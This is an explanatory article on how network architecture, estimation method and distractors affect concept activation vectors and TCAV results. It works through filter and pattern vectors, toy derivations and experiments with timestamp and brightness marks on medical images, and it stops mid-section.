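# How neural network architecture affects concept vectors and their robustness to distractors

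## Concept vectors, distractors and the parts of a network that can affect them

A concept vector is a direction in a neural network's activations that researchers take to represent something a person would recognise, such as stripes, a smile, or a ruler lying next to a mole. Researchers use concept vectors to test whether a network relies on a concept when it classifies an input. They also use them to find and remove shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no proper bearing on the task, such as a ruler in the photograph that helps a network identify melanoma. These uses require the direction to be roughly correct, but it may not be, because researchers estimate it from examples that differ in many ways besides the presence of the concept. Variation in the activations that is not due to the concept is called a distractor, and it can distort the estimate.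 The size of the error depends on the estimation method and the examples. It may also depend on the network's architecture, meaning the kinds of layers it has and how they connect.

### Activations in convolutional networks and transformers

A neural network passes an input through a series of layers. An activation is the list of numbers that one layer computes for one input. These numbers can be used as coordinates, so each input corresponds to a point in a space, and a concept vector is an arrow in that space.

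A convolutional network slides a set of small feature detectors across an image. Each layer produces a grid with one number per detector at every position, and one detector's numbers across the grid make up a channel. A late layer might have 7 × 7 positions and 512 channels, or 25,088 numbers in total. Researchers can string all of these into one long list, or they can average each channel over its 49 positions, which is called pooling, and keep only 512. Stripes at the top left and stripes at the bottom right occupy different coordinates in the long list but the same ones after pooling. Many convolutional classifiers pool anyway, just before their output.

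A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words in a text and square patches in an image. A 224-by-224-pixel image cut into 16-by-16-pixel patches gives 196 tokens. Each token has its own vector, which in the standard design keeps the same number of dimensions from the first layer to the last. Each layer adds an update to the vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Self-attention moves information between tokens by computing each token's update as a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens it has access to. Vision transformers often include an extra token, the class token, which represents the whole image instead of a single patch. The final layer computes its answer from this token.

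A simple way to compare the two layouts is to treat all the channels at one position of a convolutional network as the "token" for that position. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) did this with a ResNet, a common convolutional network, in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*

### Two ways to estimate a concept vector

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, where they called the vector a "concept activation vector" (CAV), and many later papers still follow their procedure. An analyst collects examples of a concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a comparison set without the concept, often random photographs. Kim and colleagues got results with as few as 30 concept images from a search engine. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer,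 and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The concept vector is perpendicular to that boundary, and its entries are the classifier's weights. A vector obtained this way is a filter vector.

The other, cruder estimator subtracts the mean activation of the comparison set from that of the concept examples. The result is a pattern vector, and regressing the activations on a yes/no concept label gives the same direction. *ConEx* (2026), a method for mapping where a concept matters in an image, builds its concept vectors this way.

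Both estimators are only as good as their comparison sets. Kim and colleagues noted that an analyst can replace the random images with images of rival concepts, for instance comparing stripes with dots and meshes. The resulting vector represents what distinguishes stripes from other textures, so it differs from the vector obtained with random images, although both are labelled "stripes". *ConEx* similarly draws its comparison examples from the other concepts on its list.

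A skin cancer example in *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the choice of comparison images can matter. With random images as the comparison set, classifiers for medical concepts such as "irregular streaks" reached only 50 to 65% accuracy, barely better than guessing at the low end. With images that doctors had labelled as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75%, but vectors for opposite concepts began to resemble each other. The vector for regular vascular structures had a cosine of 0.11 with the one for irregular vascular structures, and zero or less with every other concept. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared comparison set caused this. That is plausible, because two vectors that both start from "no visible vessels" will both point partly towards "visible vessels". They decided that neither set of medical vectors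 could support an interpretation.

### Signal direction and distractors

We can tell whether a concept vector is wrong by comparing it with the signal direction, which is the direction in which activations move when the concept is added to an input. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) measure this direction using pairs of images. For example, they take a photograph of a mole, insert a timestamp in the corner, run both versions through the network and subtract the original's activations from the edited version's. The two images differ only in the timestamp, so the difference in activations is the timestamp's effect.

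The vocabulary of signal and distractor reached deep learning through Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, who took it from work on brain imaging. In its simplest form the model splits an activation x into two parts:

$$x = \alpha s + \beta d$$

Here s is the signal direction, α is how strongly the concept is present, d is a distractor direction, and β is how far the input lies along d. Pahde and colleagues count any information unrelated to the concept as a distractor, including random noise and other meaningful concepts, such as grass when the vector is for "stripes".

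The model also assumes that β does not depend on whether the concept is present. A pattern vector is unaffected by distractors that vary equally in examples with and without the concept, but it picks up distractors that are correlated with the concept. For example, if most striped examples are zebras and most zebras stand on grass, the average of the striped group contains extra grass, which remains after the average of the comparison set is subtracted.

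"Distractor" can also mean an example in the comparison set, such as a picture of grass among the images without stripes. From here on, it means only a direction in activation space, as defined above, and the images are called the comparison set. Changing the comparison images changes which variation the estimator has to handle, but an experiment that swaps them is not the same as one that adds noise along a chosen direction.

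### The TCAV score

The best-known use of a concept vector is Kim and colleagues' TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors"), which measures whether the network's score for a class goes up when the activation moves slightly along the vector.

Take all the images x in a class k, for instance the zebras, and call that set X. For each image, compute the gradient g(x) of the class score at the chosen layer, which lists how fast the score rises with each entry of the activation. The dot product of the gradient with the concept vector v is the image's sensitivity to the concept. The TCAV score is the share of images for which the sensitivity is positive:

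$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of } x \in X \text{ with } g(x)\cdot v > 0}{\text{number of } x \in X}$$

Suppose the layer has two dimensions, the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8), and four zebra images have the gradients (2, 1), (1, −1), (0.5, 0) and (−1, 2). The sensitivities are 2.0, −0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. Three of the four are positive, so the score is 0.75. If the concept vector turns by about 16 degrees, to (0.8, 0.6), while the network stays the same, the sensitivities become 2.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the score rises to 1.

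Researchers usually interpret a score of 0.5 as no influence, a higher score as positive influence and a lower one as negative influence. Because even two random sets of images yield a vector, Kim and colleagues recommend repeating the procedure, typically 500 times with new random comparison images, and accepting a concept only if the scores differ significantly from 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues instead use the scores of random vectors at each layer as the baseline. Pahde and colleagues compute the share over images that contain the concept, not over all images of a class.

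The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, so a sensitivity of 0.3 counts as much as one of 2.0. If only averaging and one linear layer come between the activation and the class score, the gradient is the same for every image, so the TCAV score of any single vector is either 0 or 1 (unless the vector is exactly perpendicular to the gradient). A network can therefore get an extreme score because of the layer the analyst chose, regardless of how strong the concept is.

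### Alignment and separability

Researchers judge a concept vector by two measures, alignment and separability, which need not agree. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the vector and the known signal direction, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is a right angle. Separability is how well the vector distinguishes examples with the concept from those without it. To measure it, researchers project every activation onto the vector and compute the AUC, which is the probability that a random example with the concept lands further along the vector than a random example without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

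A vector can have good alignment but poor separability, or the reverse. For example, brightness might vary a lot between images, and brighter images might also shift slightly in the same direction as striped ones. A vector that matches the signal direction exactly has perfect alignment, but it will also pick up brightness, so a dim striped image may score lower than a bright plain one. A trained classifier avoids these errors by subtracting another coordinate that tracks brightness. The resulting filter vector separates the images well, but it points towards "striped and darker", so moving an activation along it, as TCAV does, tests both at once.

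In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) describe two directions per concept: an encoding direction, along which the network writes the concept into an activation, and a decoding direction, which an observer can use to read it back out. A detector that marks which patches of an image show a boat should use the decoding direction, but predicting how the output changes when more of the boat concept is present requires the encoding direction. Pahde and colleagues, who argue for pattern vectors, accept that filter vectors may be better for deciding whether a concept is present.

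Alignment is harder to measure than separability because it requires pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept, rather than just labelled examples. Such pairs are hard to obtain outside synthetic images and photographs with added marks.

Comparing alignment across networks requires care for two reasons. First, Pahde and colleagues average the cosine over many pairs, so no single vector can reach 1 if the concept moves the activation in a somewhat different direction for each image. A low average may reflect a poor estimate or a network in which the concept has no single direction. Second, the cosine expected by chance depends on the number of dimensions. Two random directions in m dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√m in size, which is 0.044 for 512 dimensions and 0.006 for 25,088. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore little better than chance in a pooled layer with 512 dimensions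 but far above chance in an unpooled layer with 25,088.

### How architecture could matter

Architecture could affect a concept vector through at least six factors: the number of dimensions, the activation function, normalisation, residual connections, pooling, and how widely a concept spreads over positions and channels. All six effects are hypotheses. There is good evidence that several of these factors change the activations, but testing whether they also make a concept vector more or less accurate requires separate experiments.

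The number of dimensions is the most obvious candidate. When a layer has more dimensions than there are examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even with shuffled labels. With 70 concept images and 70 comparison images in 25,088 dimensions, countless boundaries separate the groups, and the one that training finds depends partly on which images happened to be sampled. Pattern vectors also become noisier, because each dimension adds its own sampling error. However, a small piece of evidence suggests that the number of dimensions matters less. When Raghu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on ResNet layers, evening out the number of channels between early and late layers made very little difference to accuracy. But accuracy measures separability, and alignment could behave differently.

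An activation function is the nonlinear rule that a layer applies to its numbers one at a time, for example turning every negative number into zero. Because it acts on each coordinate separately, it treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports that in small trained networks the activations line up with these axes, or directly opposite them. When the function was applied along a different set of axes, the activations lined up with those instead, so the function caused the alignment. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) lists normalisation and the training algorithm among the other choices that can favour particular directions. There is little to make a classifier tilt if concepts and distractors lie on separate axes, and more if they share axes, but the finding about axes does not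 show which happens.

Normalisation layers rescale activations, which can strongly affect filter vectors. If one dimension is stretched tenfold, the signal direction's component in that dimension grows tenfold, while an unregularised classifier's weight there shrinks tenfold. Pahde and colleagues found that filter vectors came closer to the signal direction after rescaling the activations, and that pattern vectors did well with or without this step. A network whose layers keep the dimensions on a similar scale might therefore produce better filter vectors for that reason alone. ResNets normalise each channel across many images. Vision transformers normalise each token's vector across its entries, which does not equalise the dimensions in the same way. The standard version of VGG16, an older convolutional network, has no normalisation layers.

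Residual connections carry a vector past a layer unchanged, and the layer adds its output to it. If most of the vector passes through this way, a distractor that enters early will still be present near the output unless a later layer cancels it. Raghu and colleagues compared the size of the part that skips a layer with the size of what the layer adds, and found that the ratio was much higher in vision transformers than in ResNets. When they trained transformers without the residual connections in one block, the layers before that block had very little similarity to those after it. Some convolutional networks, such as ResNets, also have residual connections, while others, such as VGG16, have none, so simply comparing convolutional networks with transformers cannot isolate the effect of these connections.

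Pooling removes variation in position, which is a distractor for most purposes, but it also weakens the signal from small features. If a concept fills one of 49 positions, averaging divides its signal by 49 and independent noise by only 7, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls to a seventh of what it was at that position. Pooling can be changed separately from the rest of the architecture. When Raghu and colleagues trained vision transformers to average their patch vectors instead of using a class token, the patch vectors in the higher layers matched their own parts of the image much less closely. Papers disagree about ordinary vision transformers, which do use a class token. Raghu and colleagues found that their patch vectors preserve position right up to the final layer, whereas *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) concludes that the last layer most likely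 discards position and acts as a learned form of pooling.

How widely a concept spreads depends partly on the other five. In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18, Pahde and colleagues found sensitivity to a concept at all 7 × 7 positions, even when the concept took up a small part of the picture. In VGG16, the sensitivity stayed close to the concept. In transformers, self-attention can copy traces of a concept into tokens that do not show it, so *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) takes its tokens without the concept only from inputs that lack the concept altogether. Training also affects the spread, so two networks with the same architecture can spread information differently. Raghu and colleagues found that the early layers of large vision transformers attended to both nearby and distant patches after training on 300 million images, but did not learn to attend locally when trained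 only on the much smaller ImageNet.

The effect of layer choice can also be mistaken for an effect of architecture. In a ResNet-50, Nicolson and colleagues obtained TCAV scores at a late layer which suggested that stripes make "tiger" and "leopard" more likely, while scores at earlier layers suggested no sensitivity to stripes. Matching layers by relative depth does not remove this confusion when comparing architectures. Raghu and colleagues found that the lower half of a ResNet's layers resembles roughly the lowest quarter of a vision transformer's, so the layers halfway up each network may represent quite different features.

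## A worked example in two dimensions of how distractors turn a concept vector

In a real network we rarely know which distractors the activations contain, let alone which way they point. Pahde and colleagues avoid this problem by constructing activations of only two numbers each, with a signal and a distractor whose directions they choose. The example, which draws on work in brain imaging, is small enough to solve by hand, and the solution also applies to layers with thousands of dimensions.

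### Filters and patterns in brain imaging

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes an example with two measurement channels. The first records a brain signal with a strong heartbeat on top of it, and the second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the brain signal, so the best linear classifier has the weights (1, −1). The two weights are equally large even though the second channel contains no brain signal, so the size of a weight doesn't show how strong the signal is in that channel. A vector showing where the signal is would be (1, 0).

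Haufe and colleagues call (1, −1) a filter and (1, 0) a pattern, which is where the terms "filter vector" and "pattern vector" come from. A filter extracts a quantity from the measurements, like the decoding direction described earlier. A pattern describes how the measurements change with that quantity, like the encoding direction. A device that lets a paralysed patient communicate through brain activity needs an accurate filter, and nobody has to interpret its weights. A surgeon deciding which tissue to remove needs the pattern, and might cut in the wrong place by relying on the filter. A classifier that detects the brain's response to a stimulus may even put a large weight on data recorded before the stimulus, because subtracting this baseline makes the response easier to detect.

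A good filter responds strongly to the signal and weakly to the distractors. The pattern would be the best filter if only the response to the signal mattered. But a filter responds least to a distractor when the two are perpendicular, so the best filter points in a different direction from the pattern unless the strongest distractors are already perpendicular to the signal.

In an example from Kindermans and colleagues, the signal moves the data along (1, 0) and a distractor moves them along (1, 1). A linear regression that recovers the signal has the weights (1, −1), which are at a right angle to the distractor. With two dimensions and no other noise, turning the distractor turns the weights with it, while turning the signal changes only their length or sign.

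### Solving the example with noise

Pahde and colleagues add noise that is equally strong in every direction. Half of their activations contain the concept and half do not, and each activation x has the form

$$x = t\,(1, 0) + \varepsilon\,(\sin\tau, \cos\tau) + n$$

Here t is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, ε is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and n is noise with variance σ² in each coordinate. The angle τ sets the direction of the distractor, which is perpendicular to the signal at τ = 0° and parallel to it at τ = 90°.

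The pattern vector is easy to find. The distractor and the noise have the same mean in both groups, so they cancel when one group mean is subtracted from the other. What remains is (1, 0), the signal direction, whatever the value of τ. (This holds only if the distractor is independent of the concept.)

For the filter vector, only the direction matters, so we can write it as (1, w₂) and look for the best w₂. Projecting an activation onto (1, w₂) gives a single number. The average of that number is 1 higher in the group with the concept than in the other group, regardless of w₂. Its variance within each group is

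$$V = (\sin\tau + w_2\cos\tau)^2 + \sigma^2(1 + w_2^2)$$

The first term is what remains of the distractor, and it vanishes when w₂ = −tan τ. The second term is the price of using the second coordinate, which brings in noise of its own. Setting the derivative with respect to w₂ to zero gives the best compromise:

$$w_2 = -\frac{\sin\tau\cos\tau}{\sigma^2 + \cos^2\tau}$$

A trained classifier ends up near this value because, for a fixed gap between the means, lower variance leads to fewer mistakes. Pahde and colleagues prove this for logistic regression, which maximises a log-likelihood that is concave in the projected value. Spreading the values out around the same means therefore lowers the expected log-likelihood. Their proof for the hard-margin support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the widest empty gap between two groups, is weaker because it requires many examples and also assumes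 that a straight line separates the groups perfectly, but normally distributed groups overlap once there are enough examples. This matters little in practice, because researchers usually train the soft-margin version, which allows overlap. Its loss is convex, so the argument for logistic regression also applies to it when regularisation is weak.

When τ = 45° and σ = 0.5, w₂ = −0.5/0.75 = −2/3. The filter vector (1, −2/3) then has an alignment of 0.83 with the signal direction, an error of about 34 degrees. Its variance V is 0.42, compared with 0.75 for the pattern vector. For two normally distributed groups with equal variance, the AUC is Φ(1/√(2V)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 0.86 for the filter vector and 0.79 for the pattern vector. These numbers and those in the table follow from the formula but do not appear in the paper.

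| Distractor angle τ | w₂ | Alignment of filter vector | AUC of filter vector | AUC of pattern vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 30° | −0.43 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 45° | −0.67 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 60° | −0.87 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 66° | −0.89 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 90° | 0 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The pattern vector has an alignment of 1 in every row, but its AUC is never higher than the filter vector's. An analyst who judges concept vectors by how well they separate the examples would therefore never prefer the pattern vector. In the last row, the filter vector also has an alignment of 1, even though the distractor is most harmful there. The filter cannot cancel a distractor parallel to the signal without cancelling the signal too, so tilting the filter would not help.

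Reducing the noise can make the filter a worse concept vector. At τ = 80°, lowering σ from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the AUC from 0.75 to 0.92 but reduces the alignment from 0.85 to 0.23. When the second coordinate is less noisy, using it to cancel the distractor adds less noise to the output, so the filter tilts much further. A network with cleaner activations could therefore produce more accurate classifiers but less accurate concept vectors.

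### The general rule

The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions. Let p be the difference between the two group means, which is the pattern vector, and let Σ be the within-group covariance, assumed equal for both groups. Projecting onto a filter w gives a gap of w·p between the means and a variance of wᵀΣw within each group. The filter with the least variance for a given gap is

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1} p$$

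The eigenvectors of the covariance Σ are perpendicular axes along which the activations vary independently. Multiplying p by the inverse of Σ divides p's component along each axis by the variance along that axis. The filter vector therefore points away from directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons other than the concept. In the example above, the axes are the distractor direction, with variance 1 + σ², and the direction perpendicular to it, with variance σ².

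Filter and pattern agree when p lies along one of these axes, or more exactly when it is an eigenvector of Σ. The simpler condition given by Haufe and colleagues, that the channels be uncorrelated, is not quite enough, because the filter still tilts if the signal appears in channels with different variances. Correlated channels don't tilt the filter if p is an eigenvector. For example, if two correlated channels have equal variance and the concept moves both equally, filter and pattern both point along (1, 1).

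How far apart can the two vectors get? Let k be the condition number of Σ, which is its largest variance along any axis divided by its smallest. The cosine between filter and pattern is then at least

$$\frac{2\sqrt{k}}{1+k}$$

None of the three papers states this bound, but it follows from the Kantorovich inequality, a standard result about matrices. The bound is 0.75 for k = 5, 0.20 for k = 100, and 0.02 for k = 10,000. With σ = 0.5 the example has k = 5, and the 66° row of the table reaches the bound. The bound describes the worst case, and other directions of p can be much more favourable. For example, a distractor perpendicular to p does not tilt the filter at all, however large it is.

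In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, two groups have their means at (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel's mean differs between them. Within each group, the first channel has variance 1.02, the second has variance 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30. The best filter is (1, 2), which gives twice as much weight to the channel without signal. The correlation with the group label is 0.83 for the first channel, 0.04 for the second, and 0.92 for the filter's output. The filter's cosine with the pattern is only 0.45, close to the minimum of 0.43 that this covariance allows (neither figure is in the paper).

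Haufe and colleagues also prove a formula for converting a filter back into a pattern. For a single concept, it amounts to multiplying the filter by the covariance of all the data, with both groups pooled. In the example, this turns (1, 2) back into (1, 0), up to length. An analyst who already has a trained classifier can use the formula to correct its concept vector. If the classifier is regularised, however, the result is the pattern of the classifier's output, which may differ from the pattern of the concept label.

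For an ideal classifier with plenty of data, architecture can affect the gap between filter and pattern only through p and Σ, so layers of different kinds would give the same two vectors if they had the same p and Σ. Training can also change Σ, so two copies of one architecture could give different vectors. To predict how far a transformer's filter vectors will tilt, we would need to know how much its activations vary along each axis and where the concept lies relative to those axes.

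The example assumes that both groups have the same covariance, but an activation function may break this assumption. Kindermans and colleagues point out that when a unit sets negative values to zero, the weights feeding into it need to cancel distractors only for inputs that would give a positive value. The distractors that matter can then differ between inputs that switch the unit on and inputs that switch it off. They therefore estimated separate patterns for the two cases in VGG16. A single pattern worked about as well in all but one of the convolutional layers, but separate patterns worked better in the fully connected layers near the output. These patterns are for the network's own units, not for human concepts, but the result suggests that one linear direction may describe some layers better than others.

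### Stretching a coordinate

A filter vector can also differ from the signal direction without any correlated distractor, because the coordinates have different scales. If a concept moves two coordinates equally, along (1, 1), and both have the same amount of independent noise, the filter vector and the pattern vector are both (1, 1). Multiplying the first coordinate by ten changes both the signal direction and the pattern vector to (10, 1). The filter vector becomes (0.1, 1), because a weight of 0.1 on the stretched coordinate gives the same result as a weight of 1 on the original. The AUC stays the same, but the cosine between filter and signal falls from 1 to 0.20, which is also the bound for k = 100.

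Pahde and colleagues prove the underlying result for logistic regression without regularisation. Multiplying a coordinate by γ and dividing its weight by γ leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so the best weights for the stretched data are the old weights with that one entry divided by γ. They also describe pattern vectors as "invariant under feature scaling", which can mislead because a pattern vector does change direction, in the same way as the signal.

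The paper's own demonstration stretches the horizontal axis by a factor of 1,000. The signal lies along that axis, so a perfect filter of (1, 0) would keep its direction. But a filter estimated from a limited number of examples is never perfect. If it comes out as (1, 0.01), an error of about half a degree, stretching turns it into (0.001, 0.01), which is nearly perpendicular to the signal, with an alignment of only 0.10 (this calculation is also not in the paper).

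The scale of a coordinate can be arbitrary. One layer can multiply a coordinate by ten and the next can divide its weights for that coordinate by ten, leaving every output unchanged. Two networks can therefore compute the same function and still have filter vectors with very different alignment.

Rescaling the coordinates before training the classifier helps only if the resulting vector is used as a direction in the rescaled space. Converting the classifier's weights back to the original coordinates recovers the old filter, at least without regularisation. Rescaling each coordinate separately also leaves the correlations between them unchanged, so it would not fix the tilt caused by a diagonal distractor.

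### Strong regularisation turns a filter into a pattern

Most classifiers in practice are regularised, meaning that their training includes a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression, for instance, adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the average squared error. A short calculation, which the papers do not carry out, gives its direction:

$$w \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} p$$

Here I is the identity matrix. The penalty has the same effect on the direction as adding noise of variance λ to every coordinate, which agrees with Kindermans and colleagues' remark that such noise acts as regularisation. When λ is much larger than every variance in Σ, the matrix in brackets is almost a multiple of I, so multiplying p by its inverse gives a filter vector that points in almost the same direction as the pattern vector p.

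In the example with τ = 45° and σ = 0.5, the alignment is 0.83 without a penalty, 0.96 with λ = 1 and 0.999 with λ = 10. Over the same range, the AUC falls from 0.86 to 0.84 and then to 0.80. Logistic regression with a strong penalty on squared weights has the same limit, and so does a soft-margin SVM if the two groups are equally large. The lasso, which penalises the absolute sizes of the weights, instead removes one coordinate after another as its penalty grows, until only the coordinate with the largest covariance with the label is left. This gives the right answer here because the concept occupies one coordinate, but it would poorly describe a concept spread over hundreds.

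So filter and pattern are two ends of a range, and a paper's results for "the SVM vector" apply to one point in that range. Where the point lies depends on λ relative to the size of the activations. If one network's activations are ten times as large as another's, their variances are a hundred times as large, and λ = 1 has the effect that λ = 0.01 would have in the other network. Using the same λ for both therefore regularises them very differently. Choosing λ separately for each network by classification accuracy is also a problem, because with plenty of data it favours the weak penalties that tilt the vector most.

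### More dimensions and fewer examples

Pahde and colleagues repeated the two-dimensional experiment in 1,024 dimensions. They placed the concept in one dimension, kept the rotating distractor and added 100 more distractors in random directions. The pattern vector stayed closely aligned with the concept at every angle, while the rotating distractor turned the SVM's vector away from it. As the general rule leads us to expect, the extra dimensions do not stop the filter from tilting.

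The pattern vector is right only on average, because every dimension adds sampling error. If we ignore the 100 distractors and assume that each of the 1,024 dimensions has noise with σ = 0.5 and that the signal has length 1, the pattern vector's typical alignment with the signal is roughly 1/√(1 + 512/n), where n is the number of examples per group. This is about 0.24 for 30 examples per group and 0.81 for 1,000. (These are rough calculations, not results from the paper.) A wide layer can therefore yield a poor pattern vector even when no distractor is correlated with the concept. Anyone comparing two networks of different widths would need to account for this before attributing differences to anything else in their architecture.

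Sampling can also make a filter vector wrong, even without a distractor. In two further toy experiments, Pahde and colleagues centred the groups on (0, 1) and (5, 1) and gave both equal noise in all directions, so the ideal filter and the pattern were identical. The direction found by a hard-margin SVM went wrong once the noise was strong enough for the groups to overlap, and at σ = 1 it changed from one random sample to the next. The pattern vector still pointed in the right direction. A hard-margin boundary depends on the few examples closest to it, whereas the pattern vector is computed from means, which use all the examples.

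### A wrong answer from TCAV

The last toy experiment tests how a tilted concept vector affects a conclusion about the network. Pahde and colleagues use a linear model with weights (1, −1), which separates class A from class B perfectly. Some class A examples contain a concept that moves the activation along (1, 1). This direction is perpendicular to the weights, so adding the concept doesn't change the model's output, and the correct sensitivity is zero. They then estimate a concept vector from the class A examples with and without the concept, and rotate the distractor through 180 degrees.

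With the pattern vector, the sensitivity is zero at every angle. With the filter vector, the sensitivity depends on the distractor, which is irrelevant to the question being asked. If we apply the earlier formula with σ = 0.5 and scale the filter vector to length 1, the sensitivity at τ = 45° has a magnitude of 0.78, compared with a maximum of 1.41 for this model. At 135° it has the same magnitude but the opposite sign. The same model and concept can thus appear positively or negatively related depending on what else varies in the examples.

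A linear model's TCAV score for a single vector can only be 0 or 1, as noted earlier, and a sensitivity of exactly zero gives 0. Pahde and colleagues plot the sensitivity itself and say that zero corresponds to a score of 0.5, which isn't right for a single vector. In practice, sampling error would make the pattern vector's sensitivity slightly positive in some samples and slightly negative in others, so the score would jump between 0 and 1. Only its average over many repetitions would be close to 0.5.

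Repeating the procedure with new samples, as Kim and colleagues advise, would therefore work for the pattern vector, because its scores would not differ significantly from 0.5. But if the distractor points the same way in every sample, the filter vector tilts the same way every time, and the significance test would falsely indicate an influence. Repetition would help the filter vector only if the new comparison examples also changed the distractors.

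Rescaling a coordinate can also flip the sign of the sensitivity. In the earlier example, the concept lies along (1, 1) with equal noise in both coordinates. If the gradient of the class score is (1, −0.5), the pattern and filter vectors both give a sensitivity of 0.5. If the network then multiplies the first coordinate by ten and the next layer divides it by ten, the outputs do not change, but the gradient becomes (0.1, −0.5). The pattern vector becomes (10, 1) and still gives 0.5, while the filter vector becomes (0.1, 1) and gives −0.49. TCAV with filter vectors would therefore assign the concept opposite influences in two networks that give identical outputs for every input.

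## Planted marks in medical images, measured in nine image networks

In a toy example we know the signal direction because we chose it. To get a known direction in a real network, Pahde and colleagues added a mark to some of the medical images in a training set, trained networks on the resulting dataset, and recorded how the activations changed when they added the same mark to an image that lacked it. The distractors are whatever real skin photographs and X-rays contain, and the method doesn't require knowing their directions.

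### Timestamps on skin photographs, brightness on X-rays

The first dataset, ISIC2019, has 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight diagnostic classes. Pahde and colleagues printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images (about 45 of 4,500) and on no others, so a network could learn the timestamp as a shortcut. The second dataset has 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, and the network has to place each child in one of five age bands. For this dataset, the researchers added extra brightness as the mark to 20% of the X-rays from the middle band (92 to 137 months).

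A timestamp covers a small part of the image, so pooling dilutes it, while brightness affects every position. X-rays also vary naturally in brightness, and this variation is a distractor roughly parallel to the signal. It should make the brightness mark harder to detect but cause little tilt in a filter vector.

Both marks occur in only one class. If the comparison set includes all the classes, the timestamped images differ from it in diagnosis as well as in the timestamp, so the pattern vector, which is the difference between the group means, will point partly towards "melanoma". A comparison set of unmarked melanomas would avoid this.

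The networks did learn the marks. For four of them, Pahde and colleagues report the accuracy on clean test images and on the same images with the mark added to every one:

| Network | Skin lesions, clean | Skin lesions, all with timestamp | X-rays, clean | X-rays, all brightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| ResNet50 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
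| Vision transformer | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.38 |

The timestamp hurts VGG16 most and the vision transformer least. The order is exactly reversed for brightness, with smaller differences. So none of the four networks is generally more prone to shortcuts than the others. From these figures, the signal probably also varies in strength between networks, and a stronger signal is easier to estimate whatever the architecture.

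### Differences in training

Seven of the nine networks are convolutional. VGG16, ResNet18 and ResNet50 are older standard designs. ResNeXt50 is a ResNet that splits its convolutions into parallel groups, and ReXNet100 is a compact network whose channel count grows steadily with depth. EfficientNet-B0 and EfficientNetV2 came from automated searches for accurate designs that need little computation. The other two networks, ViT and Swin, are transformers. ViT is the standard vision transformer. Swin limits self-attention to small windows and merges neighbouring patches between stages, so its grid shrinks with depth, as it does in a convolutional network.

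All nine networks started from weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and were then trained further on the medical images. They varied in which part of ImageNet they were first trained on and in their optimiser, the rule for updating the weights during training, such as SGD or Adam.

| Network | ImageNet version | Optimiser | Layers with alignment results |
|---|---|---|---|
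| VGG16 | 1,000 classes | SGD | all 13 convolutional layers |
| ResNet18, ResNet50 | 1,000 classes | Adam | after each block |
| ResNeXt50, ReXNet100 | 1,000 classes | Adam | after each block |
| EfficientNet-B0, EfficientNetV2 | 1,000 classes | Adam | after each block |
| ViT, Swin | about 21,000 classes | SGD | one late layer |

The transformers therefore differ from the convolutional networks in early training data as well as architecture. VGG16, the only network on the list without normalisation layers or residual connections, is also the only convolutional one trained with SGD. If its filter vectors were unusually poor, we could not tell which of these differences was responsible.

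The comparison between ResNet18 and ResNet50 is the closest to a fair one, because they share an optimiser, a learning rate and a method for setting the starting weights. They still differ in depth, block design and width. The last layer has 512 channels in ResNet18 and 2,048 in ResNet50.

### Alignment and separability by layer

As before, alignment is the cosine with the known direction, averaged over pairs of images with and without the mark, and separability is an AUC.

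In VGG16, the pattern vector had significantly higher alignment than the filter vector of a support vector machine (SVM) at all 13 convolutional layers, for both the timestamp and brightness. The SVM's vector was better at separating marked from unmarked images. The other six convolutional networks showed the same trend, in comparisons that also included filter vectors from lasso, ridge regression and logistic regression. The toy example predicts this trade-off, which appears here in networks with very different layers and in activations that were learned rather than designed.

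The ranking also seems to hold when the training changes. An earlier version of the paper by Pahde and colleagues lists different starting weights for ResNet18, SGD instead of Adam, and half as many passes through the skin images, and reports the same ranking.

We can't tell from these results which architecture gives the best concept vectors. Pahde and colleagues plot the alignment curves separately for each network and compare estimators only within each network. Comparing the curves across networks would be misleading for two reasons.

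The first is that, as noted earlier, the average cosine can have a ceiling below 1, and this ceiling may differ between networks. Suppose we scale every pair's known direction to length 1. The best possible concept vector is then the average of these directions, and its alignment equals the length of that average. With many pairs, this works out as

$$\text{ceiling} \approx \sqrt{c}$$

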